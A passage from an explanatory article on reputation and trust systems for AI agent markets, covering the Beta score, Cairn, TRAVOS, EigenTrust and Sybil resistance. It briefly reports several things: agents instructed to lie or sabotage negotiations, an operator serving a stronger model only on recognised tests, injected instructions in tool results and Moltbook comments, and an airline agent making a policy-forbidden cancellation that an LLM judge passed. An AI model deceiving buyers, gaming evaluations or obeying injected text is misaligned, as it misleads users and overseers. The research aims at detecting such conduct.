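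A secure connection shows that the card came from the domain. Operators can also sign their cards, so a buyer can check who signed a card and whether anyone has altered it since. Neither check shows that LinguaBot can translate a contract.

Naming services have the same limitation. The Agent Name Service, which security researchers proposed in 2025, would work much like the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. The assistant would look up a name and receive the agent's address and a certificate linking the name to a cryptographic key. The official registry for the Model Context Protocol, which lists tools rather than agents, checks that publishers control the account or domain in a tool's name. Anyone can join ERC-8004, an agent registry on the Ethereum blockchain.

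A registry could also give applicants test jobs, such as translating ten clauses for which it already has good translations. But an operator who recognises the test could use an expensive model for it and a cheap one for customers, so the tests would have to look like ordinary jobs and continue after the agent joins.

### Combining brokers with reputation

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAPS, a system without a central broker. The paper compares language-model agents to the devices in an ad-hoc network, which come and go and pass messages to one another without fixed infrastructure. In RAPS, every agent has its own broker and its own records of other agents' conduct.

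Each agent has a description of the work it can take on. When an agent finishes a step, its broker compares the result with the other agents' descriptions and picks up to three agents whose descriptions are close enough in meaning. It then removes any with too bad a record and sends the result to the rest. Another component, the watchdog, judges what they produce and updates their records. Agents also rewrite their descriptions as the work proceeds. In one example, a general mathematical analyst became a specialist in problems about distance, speed and time.

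Each record starts as if the other agent had done one good job and one bad one, so the estimated share of bad work is 0.5. The broker excludes agents with an estimate of 0.7 or more. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight with every new judgement. One bad result therefore raises a new agent's estimate to 1.9/2.8, or 0.68, and a second in a row raises it to 0.77, which excludes the agent. Agents can also use other agents' experience, but they give it less weight than their own.

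In the main experiment, five agents answered questions from five standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Li and colleagues compared RAPS with single agents, fixed arrangements such as chains and debates, workflows optimised in advance, and systems with a central controller. RAPS scored 90.0 per cent on average. The best competitor, G-Designer, which plans the connections between agents in advance, scored 88.0 per cent, and a single agent without special prompting scored 81.0 per cent. Some differences were small. On general knowledge, RAPS beat G-Designer by 1.9 points, which is about three of the test's 153 questions.

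Reputation made little difference when all the agents were trying to help. Removing it lowered the general knowledge score by 1.3 points, while preventing agents from rewriting their descriptions lowered it by 2.6 points. Reputation mattered much more when Li and colleagues instructed some agents to lie. With three of five agents lying, RAPS scored 83.0 per cent with reputation and 33.3 per cent without it, while the best competitor scored 32.0 per cent. In a system with a central controller, the score fell from 84.3 to 13.7 per cent when the controller lied.

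RAPS also became more accurate as Li and colleagues added agents, while a simple chain became less accurate. RAPS's running time stayed roughly stable, whereas G-Designer and GPTSwarm, another system that plans connections in advance, took more than two hours with 20 agents.

These results come from a much easier setting than an open market. The agents and watchdogs all used the same base model, so the watchdogs may miss mistakes they would make themselves. The liars had simple instructions to lie, whereas an operator planning to cheat would probably have its agent do good work first. Every broker also needs access to all the agents' descriptions. Five agents can easily keep copies, but in a large open network somebody would have to maintain the collection, which would bring back the directory.

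### Messages, failures and popularity

Suppose the assistant belongs to a network of 100 agents with four links each, and 20 of the others are translators. The table shows how many messages it takes to get the job to a translator, assuming a flood reaches the whole network and translators reply to the assistant directly.

| Method | Messages | What a single failure can stop | Who tends to get the work |
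|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | 3 | All searches | Agents at the top of the list |
| Broker | 2 | All jobs | Agents the broker prefers |
| Open call to everyone | Up to 120 | The job of the agent that failed | Agents with the best bids |
| Flooding | Up to 322 | Very little | Agents that reply first |
| One chain of six referrals | Up to 13 | Chains that include the failed agent | Agents that many others know |

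The figure for the directory excludes the messages needed to keep it up to date. If all 100 agents renew their entries every hour, they send 2,400 messages a day. This is worthwhile if agents make thousands of searches a day, but not if they make only three. Referrals take few messages, but a single chain of them may end without finding any of the 20 translators.

Well-connected agents make searching faster. Fraigniaud and Giakkoupis (2009) studied a version of Kleinberg's grid in which a few nodes have very many long-range links, as in many real networks. They found that greedy search takes about (log n)^(α−1) steps, where α is between 2 and 3 and measures how quickly nodes become rarer as their number of links grows. If α is 2.5, this is about (log n)^1.5 steps, compared with (log n)² in the original model.

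The drawback is that popularity can reinforce itself, because an agent that many others know gets more jobs, which bring it more ratings and referrals. Suppose buyers choose each translator with a probability proportional to one plus the number of jobs it has done. A translator that happened to get nine early jobs is then ten times as likely to get the next one as an equally good translator that got none. Buyers learn little about the less popular agents, and if the popular one fails, many buyers need a replacement at the same time.

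A directory can reduce this effect by putting some little-known agents near the top of its results. The assistant can also give some of its less important jobs, such as restaurant menus, to translators with short records. It would lose little if one of them made a mistake, and it would have more agents to choose from when the next contract arrived.

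## Scoring an agent from its past work

An agent's score has to reflect the number of contracts in its record as well as the share that went well. Suppose the assistant can read the records of two translation agents. One got eight of ten contracts right, and the other got both of its two right. The second has a higher success rate, 100 per cent against 80, but two contracts are little evidence. An agent that is right only half the time would still get both right in a quarter of cases.

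### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that many later systems use. It assumes that an agent has a fixed but unknown probability p of doing a job correctly, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence arrives. After r successes and s failures, Bayes' theorem weights each value of p by

pʳ(1 − p)ˢ,

which is the chance that an agent with that value would produce such a record. These weights form a curve called a Beta distribution, and its average is the agent's score:

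(r + 1) / (r + s + 2) = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 come from counting gaps on a line from 0 to 1. Here p is a random point on the line, and each job is another random point, which counts as a success if it lands to the left of p. After r successes and s failures, the points, including p, divide the line into r + s + 2 gaps, and r + 1 of these are to the left of p. To someone who knows only the order of the points, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap, so the probability that the next job succeeds is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

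An agent without a record scores 0.5. The translator with eight successes in ten scores 9/12 and the one with two in two scores 3/4, so both get 0.75.

The two translators have the same score, but the assistant knows much more about the first. Under the formula's assumptions, the chance that the first translator is right less than half the time is about 3 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the second. But the second is also more likely to be right more than 80 per cent of the time, with a 49 per cent chance compared with 38 per cent for the first.

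This difference doesn't affect the decision about a single contract. The expected value of hiring, 50p − 40, depends only on the average and equals −2.5 for both translators, so the assistant should hire neither. The difference matters when the assistant plans ahead. One more success would raise the second translator's average to 0.80 but the first's only to 0.77, so the assistant would learn more from a trial job with the second. The second translator's two good ratings are also easier to fake than the first's eight.

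The second translator's score also depends more on the starting assumption. If the assistant assumed that translators were right 95 per cent of the time, and gave that assumption the weight of 20 jobs, the first would score 0.90 and the second 0.95.

Jøsang and Ismail also allowed for partial success. A buyer can count a mediocre translation as half a success and half a failure. Ratings for more valuable jobs can carry more weight, so that a long list of trivial jobs does not dominate the score.

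### How Cairn collects ratings

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built the Beta score into a working service called Cairn. It holds ratings of tools, data sources and agents, and an agent uses it in a loop of three steps:

1. Check: the agent looks up the score of whatever it is about to use, along with the reasons earlier users gave.
2. Use: the agent calls the tool or hires the other agent.
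3. Rate: the agent submits its own rating, which Cairn adds to a permanent log.

Each rating is a number from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). A written rubric describes each level so that different raters mean roughly the same thing by 0.7. Raters also give each rating a weight of 1 if they used what they are rating, or 0.5 if they only inspected it. They can add a description of the task, their reasons, a list of what failed, and separate marks for qualities such as accuracy, speed, cost and safety.

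Earlier reputation systems for online services never got beyond prototypes because too few people submitted ratings. Cairn automates the ratings for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After each web search or tool call, a small language model reads the request and part of the result, then writes the rating. The result may contain text meant to manipulate the model, so the rubric gives the lowest score to any content that tries to issue instructions.

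The written reasons also let agents search for a tool by describing a task. Chard and colleagues tested this on 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. The top result was the tool the agent had used in 36 per cent of cases, and the top five results included it in 65 per cent. For tools with mostly bad ratings, the top five included the tool in only 34 per cent of cases, because complaints resemble task descriptions less than success stories do. An agent therefore can't conclude that a tool is safe just because the search returned no warning about it.

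### Decay and shrinkage

Cairn changes the Beta score in two ways. The first is decay: every rating loses half its weight every three days, so that the score follows a service that gets better or worse. The second is shrinkage, which pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If n is the total weight of the ratings after decay, then

confidence = n / (n + k), where k = 3, and

score = confidence × Beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

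If all their ratings are fresh, the first translator has n = 10 and a confidence of 10/13, or 0.77. The second has n = 2 and a confidence of 0.4. After six days without new ratings, every rating has a quarter of its original weight. The first translator then has two successes and half a failure, which gives a Beta score of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.45.

| | Eight of ten right | Two of two right |
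|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cairn score with fresh ratings | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Cairn score after six days without ratings | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Shrinkage also limits the damage a single rater can do. One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score from 0.5 to 0.458. Cairn always reports the confidence next to the score, and it does not recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3.

These settings suit tools that agents call hundreds of times a day better than they suit translators. If a translator received one perfect rating a week, its confidence would never rise above 0.29, so Cairn would never recommend it. With one perfect rating a day, its score would peak at 0.72. An assistant that needs a success probability of at least 0.8 for a contract would reject this translator if it mistook the Cairn score for a probability. It would do better to check the Beta score and the confidence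 separately.

### Cairn's simulations

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in simulated communities where some agents did bad work and others gave false ratings. They set k to 5 and repeated each experiment 100 times. When agents were unreliable but gave honest ratings, their final scores differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average, so shrinkage distorts the score very little when there are many ratings.

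The researchers measured how well the scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They used F1, which combines the share of these agents that were identified with the share of flagged agents that were correctly flagged. A perfect F1 is 1.

| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to the score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

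The strict filter prevents the system from learning, even though it seems like the most cautious rule. Agents that fall below the cutoff get no more jobs, so they receive no new ratings, and the little evidence against them fades.

A filter that drops a dishonest agent after one failure protects buyers from that agent, even if the record never becomes strong enough to identify it as dishonest. A low F1 therefore doesn't mean that buyers received more bad work. The main drawback is that the filter also drops honest agents that had bad luck. After a failed first job, decay moves an agent's score back towards 0.5 but never all the way, so the agent stays below the threshold however long it waits. Newcomers do little better, because one perfect rating gives a confidence of only 0.17 when k is 5.

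Choosing agents with probability proportional to their scores avoids this, but it sends some buyers to bad agents. Suppose 15 good translators score 0.9 and five bad ones score 0.1. The bad ones would get 3.6 per cent of the jobs. A faulty contract leaves the buyer 50 worse off than a correct one, so buyers would lose about 1.8 per contract on average.

*FlyRoute* (2026) presents a system for assigning queries to agents and warns that always choosing the best-known agent leaves too little evidence about new and updated ones. The system therefore gives extra chances to agents with few recorded examples, but only on queries that fit their skills. A market could further reduce the losses from these trials by trying agents of uncertain quality on jobs where a buyer can easily check the result.

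Some simulated agents worked well at first and then gave only wrong answers. The scores exposed 95 per cent of them before the simulation ended, and the rest in longer runs. When agents chose partners in proportion to their scores, an exposed agent lost most of its work. Its bad ratings then faded, others hired it again, and the scores exposed it again. Keeping bad ratings for longer than good ones would make this cycle less frequent, but it would also slow an agent's recovery after its operator fixed a fault.

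The method failed when too many raters lied. Agents that gave everyone else a rating of 0 did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system began to rate nearly all the honest agents as bad. The change is probably sudden because a good agent's average rating roughly equals the share of its raters who are honest. When that share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, the average falls only a little, but it drops below 0.5. Cliques whose members praised one another also escaped detection once they were in the majority. A single operator could create such a majority with a Sybil attack.

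### A field test on Moltbook

Chard and colleagues also tried the rubric on real agents. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents. The average rating was above 0.65 for 73 per cent of the agents and below 0.35 for 10 per cent. The comments of the low-rated group were mostly lazy or self-promoting, not malicious. The model also flagged 18 attempts to slip instructions to other agents.

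These ratings were almost unrelated to karma, the site's measure of how much others like an agent's posts. The correlation was 0.02, and the median karma was 117 in the low-rated group and 116 in the high-rated group. Karma would therefore be a poor reputation score for what the judge measured.

It is less clear whether the judge measured trustworthiness. It rated comments, and an agent that writes thoughtful comments may still translate contracts badly. There was no independent record of the agents' reliability to compare the ratings with. The scoring formula partly accounted for this uncertainty, because three half-weight ratings can move an agent's score by only 0.07 from 0.5.

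A second language model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the same comments, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with the first set. The two models agreed most about very good and very bad comments and least about those in the middle.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges built from five openly available models choose the better of two answers. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same calculation, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

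### Who decides that a job succeeded

All these formulas start from a list of successes and failures, so someone or something has to judge each result. A program can check whether a file arrived on time or whether code passes its tests. Judging a translation often means choosing between an expensive human expert and a cheap language model.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several ways of judging agents that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop in 2,160 simulated conversations. When a language model that read the conversations judged the same one twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. But its verdicts matched those from checking the final database against the correct result only 56.2 per cent of the time.

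In one conversation, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. Two human annotators examined 120 conversations and confirmed 11 such forbidden changes. The judge passed at least ten of them, and a stronger model passed six. When Im gave the stronger model the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

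A very simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. Someone has to specify in advance what the task calls for, which is easy for a cancellation but much harder for a translation. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that checking only the final database cannot show where an agent went wrong.

Language models have been better judges in other settings. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a strong model judged agents on 50 tasks with a separate rubric for each task, and it agreed with human judges on 96 per cent of 941 decisions. The narrower questions and the stronger model may both have helped. Results for one kind of work may not carry over to another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as judges and found that some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one test to another. It also found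 that judges that give consistent verdicts when asked again are often strongly biased by the order in which they see the answers. The models showed little preference for long answers, which had been a concern with earlier judges.

A judge's errors don't average out as ratings accumulate. Suppose a judge passes 95 per cent of good translations and half of the bad ones. A translator that is right 60 per cent of the time will then appear to be right 77 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5), and a thousand ratings will only make the wrong figure look more certain. If a market knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards:

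true success rate = (0.77 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.6.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds error rates into its estimates. For a translation market, experts would have to estimate those rates by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts.

It is better to calculate reputation scores with ordinary code than with a language model. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five language-model agents negotiate a series of deals while one secretly tried to prevent any agreement. In one version, the agents only counted each other's good and bad actions, and a program calculated Beta scores from the counts. In the other versions, the model both rated the agents and updated their scores, using either a fixed rubric or its own criteria. The best version depended on the model, but only the Beta version reliably identified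 the saboteur in every condition.

The scores raised the share of negotiations that ended in agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents were also told how to use them, because knowing who the saboteur was did not help by itself.

A rating given on the day of delivery will usually be too high, because the assistant's operator discovers a faulty contract translation only after acting on it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose records that allow later disputes and reversals. Each rating would also include how rigorous the check was, so that an expert's review counts for more than an automatic scan. They have not yet tested the design, and how to quantify a check's rigor remains an open problem.

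### How fast to forget

Jøsang and Ismail's version of forgetting counts jobs, not days. Each new rating multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, the total evidence can never exceed

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 jobs,

so even an agent that never fails cannot score above 11/12, or 0.92.

A lower factor makes the score react faster. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of an agent that succeeds five times and then fails once. Without forgetting, the failure lowers its Beta score from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, the failure lowers the score from 0.75 to just under 0.5.

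ElSalamouny and colleagues then calculated the average error of such scores for agents that switch between hidden states, such as always succeeding and always failing. Forgetting helped only when agents stayed in one state for a long time and switched occasionally. Old ratings remained useful for agents that never switched. When agents switched constantly, recent ratings were a poor guide to the next job, and the long-run average was the best predictor. Even where forgetting helped, the score's accuracy depended heavily on the exact forgetting factor, and the researchers knew of no established method for choosing it.

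Agents built on language models probably change abruptly with each new version. If operators declare new versions, a market can cut the weight of older ratings at each declaration and otherwise let it decline slowly. The main reason to keep some gradual decline is that operators may not declare every change.

Designers also disagree about how to treat an agent that has had no work for a while. In Cairn, its score drifts towards 0.5. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, the score stays the same but confidence in it falls. *MiniRep* (2026), which combines the answers of several agents, leaves the score unchanged. Lowering only the confidence seems best for translators, because a month without work makes the record less certain but doesn't suggest that the agent's work has got worse.

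### One score or one for each kind of work

A single score can hide an agent's lack of experience in hard work behind its success in easy work. Chishti and colleagues imagine two agents applying to do a security check on a financial program that controls $10 million. The first has fixed 500 bugs with a success rate of 92 per cent, but it has done only ten security checks, which an automatic scanner verified. The second has fixed 50 bugs and completed 30 security checks, 85 per cent of which human experts judged successful. The first agent has the better overall record, but separate records for debugging and security would show that the second is the better choice.

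*TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a list of numbers that describe its reputation across topics. The system turns a buyer's request into a similar list and looks for agents whose reputation matches it, so nobody has to fix the categories in advance.

Splitting the record leaves less evidence in each part. If a translator has completed 30 jobs without a mistake, its Beta score is 31/32, or 0.97. If those jobs cover six kinds of document equally, each separate score is only 6/7, or 0.86. One compromise is to count related work at a reduced weight. For example, if business letters have a weight of 0.25 when scoring contract work, five contracts and 20 letters completed without a mistake count as ten jobs, for a score of 11/12, or 0.92. The right weight depends on how well success with letters predicts success with contracts, which a market could estimate from translators that do both.

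### What to show for a newcomer

Cairn gives an agent without ratings a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, which distinguishes it from an agent with a long, mediocre record. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) instead starts newcomers at 0. It is a proposal from an individual at the company SwarmSync.AI, and the draft expired in September 2026. SwarmScore gives agents up to 400 points for browser tasks and up to 600 for paid transactions over the past 90 days. To calculate the transaction score, it divides the number of transactions by 50, then multiplies the result by the success rate and by 600.

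If their contracts were paid transactions, the translator with eight successes in ten would get 96 points and the one with two in two would get 24. This rewards experience, but it can reward volume over quality. An agent that succeeds in 30 of 50 transactions gets 360 points, while one that succeeds in all ten gets 120. A newcomer also gets the same score as an agent that has failed at everything.

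Starting scores at 0 makes it pointless for an agent to whitewash its record by taking a new name. In Cairn, a new name would return a bad agent's score to 0.5, but Cairn would not recommend the agent until it had earned new ratings.

*Anduin* (2026) describes a reputation system based on payments between agents, in which a new provider remains unrated until at least one buyer with a history similar to the searcher's has used it. Buyers without any history may have to start from a list of approved providers.

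Newcomers can rise quickly if they get work. *Holos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which one excellent agent and one weak agent joined halfway through. Their scores soon separated, and the excellent agent later received more work than the established agents. To help newcomers get their first jobs in a real market, Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks, work in an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, or a larger deposit.

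## Using what other agents report

Suppose the assistant has hired LinguaBot twice, and it completed both contracts correctly. The Beta score gives a probability of 0.75 that it will complete the next one correctly, slightly below the 0.8 that would make hiring worthwhile. Then another buyer reports that LinguaBot got 18 of its 20 contracts right. If the assistant adds those contracts to its own two, the score rises to 21/24, or 0.88, and hiring LinguaBot becomes worthwhile.

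This treats the other buyer's experience as if it were the assistant's own, which can mislead the assistant even when that buyer is honest. LinguaBot's operator may use a better model for large customers than for small ones. The other buyer may accept any readable translation, while the assistant needs every clause to be legally exact. Reports can also overlap. If only D has worked with E, and B and C both repeat what D told them, then A hears two reports based on one agent's experience. The origin of a claim is especially easy to lose when language-model agents pass it on in ordinary prose. The other buyer may also be lying, perhaps because it is a rival of LinguaBot or belongs to the same operator.

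### Combining reports with direct experience

Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, proposed a reputation model that takes an agent's social relations into account. It also builds a general reputation out of narrower ones, so a reputation as a good translator might combine accuracy, punctuality and price. In the fuller version that Sabater described in a monograph, an agent starts from its direct experience and adds three types of reputation:

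- Witness reputation comes from agents that have dealt with the candidate.
- Neighbourhood reputation comes from what the agent knows about others linked to the candidate, such as its business partners.
- System reputation is a default based on the candidate's role, such as membership of a translators' association.

The last two help when nobody has dealt with the candidate, but they base its reputation on those it is associated with. A good new translator would start with a poor reputation if its operator's other agents had done bad work.

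FIRE, the model by Huynh and colleagues, also uses direct experience, roles and witnesses. Its main addition is certified reputation, in which a candidate collects references from past customers and shows them to new ones. A new customer then doesn't have to search for witnesses, but it sees only the references the candidate chose to show. FIRE combines the four sources in a weighted average, giving less weight to sources with little evidence. It also tracks how credible each reporter has been.

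In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), an agent decides whether to ask witnesses by checking how reliable its own experience is. It calculates a Beta score from that experience, then the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.2, two successful contracts out of two give a probability of 0.69, while 20 out of 22 give 0.99. The agent asks others only if this probability is below a minimum, because an agent with plenty of experience gains little from reports and still risks being misled.

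### How TRAVOS discounts a witness

If all witnesses were honest and the candidate treated everyone alike, the assistant could add up the successes and failures the witnesses reported. But this method would let a witness gain influence by inventing a long history. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, a report of 200 successes and 200 failures lowers a score of 0.66, based on more than 800 jobs, to 0.61. A report of 5,000 of each lowers the same score to 0.51.

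TRAVOS therefore checks each witness's earlier reports against what happened afterwards. It sorts reports into five bands by the success rate they imply (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on). Suppose a witness reports eight successes and two failures for LinguaBot, which gives a Beta score of 0.75 and falls in the 0.6 to 0.8 band. The assistant looks up the jobs it gave to other agents after the same witness made a report in that band. From the results, it calculates the probability that the true success rate for such jobs lies between 0.6 and 0.8. This probability, ρ, is the witness's accuracy.

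TRAVOS then moves the report towards one that carries no information. It keeps a fraction ρ of the distance between the report's average and 0.5, and widens the uncertainty in the same proportion. The table shows how much the report about LinguaBot would count.

| Jobs that succeeded after similar reports | Accuracy ρ | What "eight successes, two failures" counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier reports | 0.20 | 0.5 successes, 0.3 failures |
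| 7 of 10 | 0.54 | 2.1 successes, 0.8 failures |
| 2 of 10 | 0.01 | Almost nothing |

Ten jobs reported by an unknown witness therefore count for less than one of the assistant's own. If 70 of 100 jobs that followed similar reports had succeeded, ρ would be about 0.97 and the report would count almost in full.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 providers whose true success rates ranged from 0 to 1. They compared it with an extension of the Beta system that ignores reports far from the average. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's estimates were at least as accurate as the Beta extension's and improved as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses. When all the witnesses lied, both systems did worse than a buyer that assumed a success rate of 0.5 for every provider, though TRAVOS was less misled. When witnesses were imprecise rather than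 dishonest, the Beta extension did slightly better at first.

Filtering out unusual reports works only if most witnesses are honest. Teacy and colleagues point out that this fails when nobody has dealt with a candidate, because then only agents with a reason to lie have anything to report. TRAVOS avoids this problem, but it takes time to learn. With half the witnesses lying and only ten past dealings with each, a buyer that used their reports could temporarily make worse estimates than one that relied on its own experience. The effect disappeared with 20 dealings.

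In a market with thousands of buyers, the assistant may never hear from the same witness 20 times. It could ask others how accurate a witness has been, but it would have to judge their answers too.

### EigenTrust

In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, dealt with this circularity by calculating everybody's score at once. An agent's score depends on the ratings others give it, and each rating counts in proportion to the rater's own score. The method was designed for file-sharing networks and works as follows:

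1. Each agent i subtracts its bad experiences with agent j from its good ones. If the result is negative, it becomes 0.
2. Agent i divides each result by the sum of its results. The quotients, cᵢⱼ, add up to 1. This prevents an agent from gaining influence by giving its friends enormous ratings.
3. The designers choose some pre-trusted peers. The list p gives each of them an equal share of the starting trust and everybody else 0.
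4. In each round, every agent passes on the trust it holds, giving agent j the share cᵢⱼ.
5. Before the next round, a fraction a of all the trust returns to the pre-trusted peers. This is the restart.
6. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing.

If t is the list of scores and C is the table of all the cᵢⱼ, the final scores satisfy

t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + a p.

Cᵀ is the table C with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying by it adds up the trust each agent receives instead of the trust it gives. An agent that has rated nobody positively passes its trust to the pre-trusted peers.

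Suppose five agents trust one another as follows:

```
A trusts B 0.5, C 0.5
B trusts A 1.0
C trusts A 0.4, B 0.4, D 0.2
D trusts E 1.0
E trusts D 1.0
```

C's figures could come from having ten more good experiences than bad ones: four more with A, four more with B and two more with D. D and E belong to the same operator and praise only each other.

Without a restart, C passes a fifth of its trust to D in every round, and none of it comes back. A, B and C have lost about half their trust after 15 rounds and eventually lose all of it to D and E, which pass it back and forth.

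Now let A be the only pre-trusted peer and let a = 0.2. A starts with all the trust. In the first round, it passes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to each of B and C, and the restart returns 0.2 to A. The table shows the first three rounds and the final scores.

| Agent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
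| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

D and E now hold about 14 per cent. In the final state, the trust they receive from C in each round replaces what the restart takes away, so their total is

(1 − a)/a × (trust C places in D) = 4 × 0.2 × 0.178 = 0.14.

Their operator could add a hundred more names to the group without increasing this total. Raising a to 0.5 reduces the total to 3 per cent, while lowering a to 0.05 increases the total to 46 per cent. But a larger a also makes the scores depend more on the choice of A and less on what agents have experienced.

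The operator still gains from having two names. If D were alone and praised nobody, its trust would flow back to A and its score would be 0.03. Adding E raises D's own score to 0.08.

The scores are also relative, because they always add up to 1. A's 0.44 does not mean that A does 44 per cent of its jobs correctly, so the assistant cannot compare that score with the 0.8 it requires for a contract. Step 1 also loses information, because an agent that has cheated C ten times looks the same to C as one C has never met.

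### EigenTrust's simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted ones and varying numbers of malicious ones that shared fake files. For each peer, the system picked several others, in a way that no peer could control, to calculate that peer's score separately and take a majority vote.

EigenTrust reduced fake downloads from about 87 per cent of the total to about 10 per cent when 40 per cent of peers were malicious and praised one another. Kamvar and colleagues attributed most of the remaining fakes to honest users' mistakes. Without the pre-trusted peers, mutual praise greatly raised the malicious peers' scores.

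Malicious peers did better against EigenTrust when they mixed good files with fake ones. When half their files were good, 28 per cent of downloads were fake. They did better still when some peers shared only good files and used the trust they earned to recommend others that shared only fakes. By providing 500 good files, this group spread about 5,000 fake ones, compared with about 2,500 when every malicious peer provided both. EigenTrust is vulnerable to this attack because it assumes that peers that provide good files also give honest ratings. Yu and Singh's referral networks avoid that assumption by keeping separate estimates of how well an agent works and how well it recommends.

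The simulations assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. Kamvar and colleagues noted that a malicious group with more than 40 per cent of the network could corrupt the majority vote. One operator with many false names could form such a group. The operator could also take over the 10 per cent of downloads that the system reserves for peers with no trust, so honest newcomers would almost never be chosen. The researchers proposed making each newcomer solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but this would also keep out honest software agents.

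### Who picks the pre-trusted peers

Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing a very small number of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers and earliest users, who have little reason to destroy what they built. They warned against choosing any member of a malicious group and left the best way to choose pre-trusted peers to later research.

The choice has a large effect on the example above. With a still at 0.2, the share of trust that D and E hold depends on which agent is pre-trusted:

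| Only pre-trusted peer | Share held by D and E |
|---|---|
| B | 11% |
| A | 14% |
| C | 24% |
| D | 100% |

C is honest, but its overly generous rating of D is enough to increase the pair's share considerably. If the designers choose D by mistake, the honest agents end up with nothing.

In a market for translators, the founders may sell translations themselves, which gives them a reason to choose their own agents as pre-trusted peers. Each buyer could instead choose its own. The assistant might pick agents that its operator also runs, along with a few long-standing partners. Buyers would not have to agree on whom to trust, but somebody would have to calculate a separate set of scores for each buyer. A new buyer with no partners would still have to use somebody else's list.

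### Why a score cannot treat all names alike

Calculating scores only from who rated whom, with no privileged peers, would be fairer, but such scores cannot be safe from Sybil attacks unless they are trivial, as when everybody gets the same score. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved this in 2005 for what they called symmetric scores, which depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping two agents' names and all their ratings also swaps their scores.

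To prove this, suppose A has a higher score than E in the network above. E's operator creates five new names and has them rate one another exactly as A, B, C, D and E do. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric score must give A and its copy the same score, although no honest agent has ever dealt with the copy. E's operator, who initially ranked below A, now controls a name that ranks equal to it.

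EigenTrust becomes symmetric if the restart gives every name an equal share, so an operator with 95 of 100 names would receive 95 per cent of the restart. Choosing pre-trusted peers breaks the symmetry, because the attacker can copy A's ratings but not A's place on the pre-trusted list.

The result rules out a neutral score only when operators can create as many names as they like. If an authority limits each operator to one name, the operator cannot create the copies. Without such a limit, the score has to start from somebody's point of view.

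### Limiting influence with links

Flow-based systems start from the buyer and treat trust like water in pipes. Each link's capacity is the amount of trust one agent extends to another. The buyer's trust in a stranger is the largest amount that can flow to the stranger through all the paths between them. This amount can't exceed the total capacity of the links it has to cross.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to a dishonest operator's agents, each with a capacity of 10. The operator can create thousands of names and connect them with links of capacity 1,000, but at most 20 units of trust can flow to the whole group. The limit depends on how much trust honest agents have extended to the group, not on how many names the operator has. An attacker can still improve its rank by lowering a competitor's score. If the only path to a competitor runs through the attacker, the attacker can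 reduce the competitor's score to 0 by removing its link to that competitor.

Ostra (2008) used this approach to limit spam, SumUp (2009) to limit fake votes, and Bazaar (2011) to limit fraud in online marketplaces. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) extended Bazaar's method to payments between AI agents.

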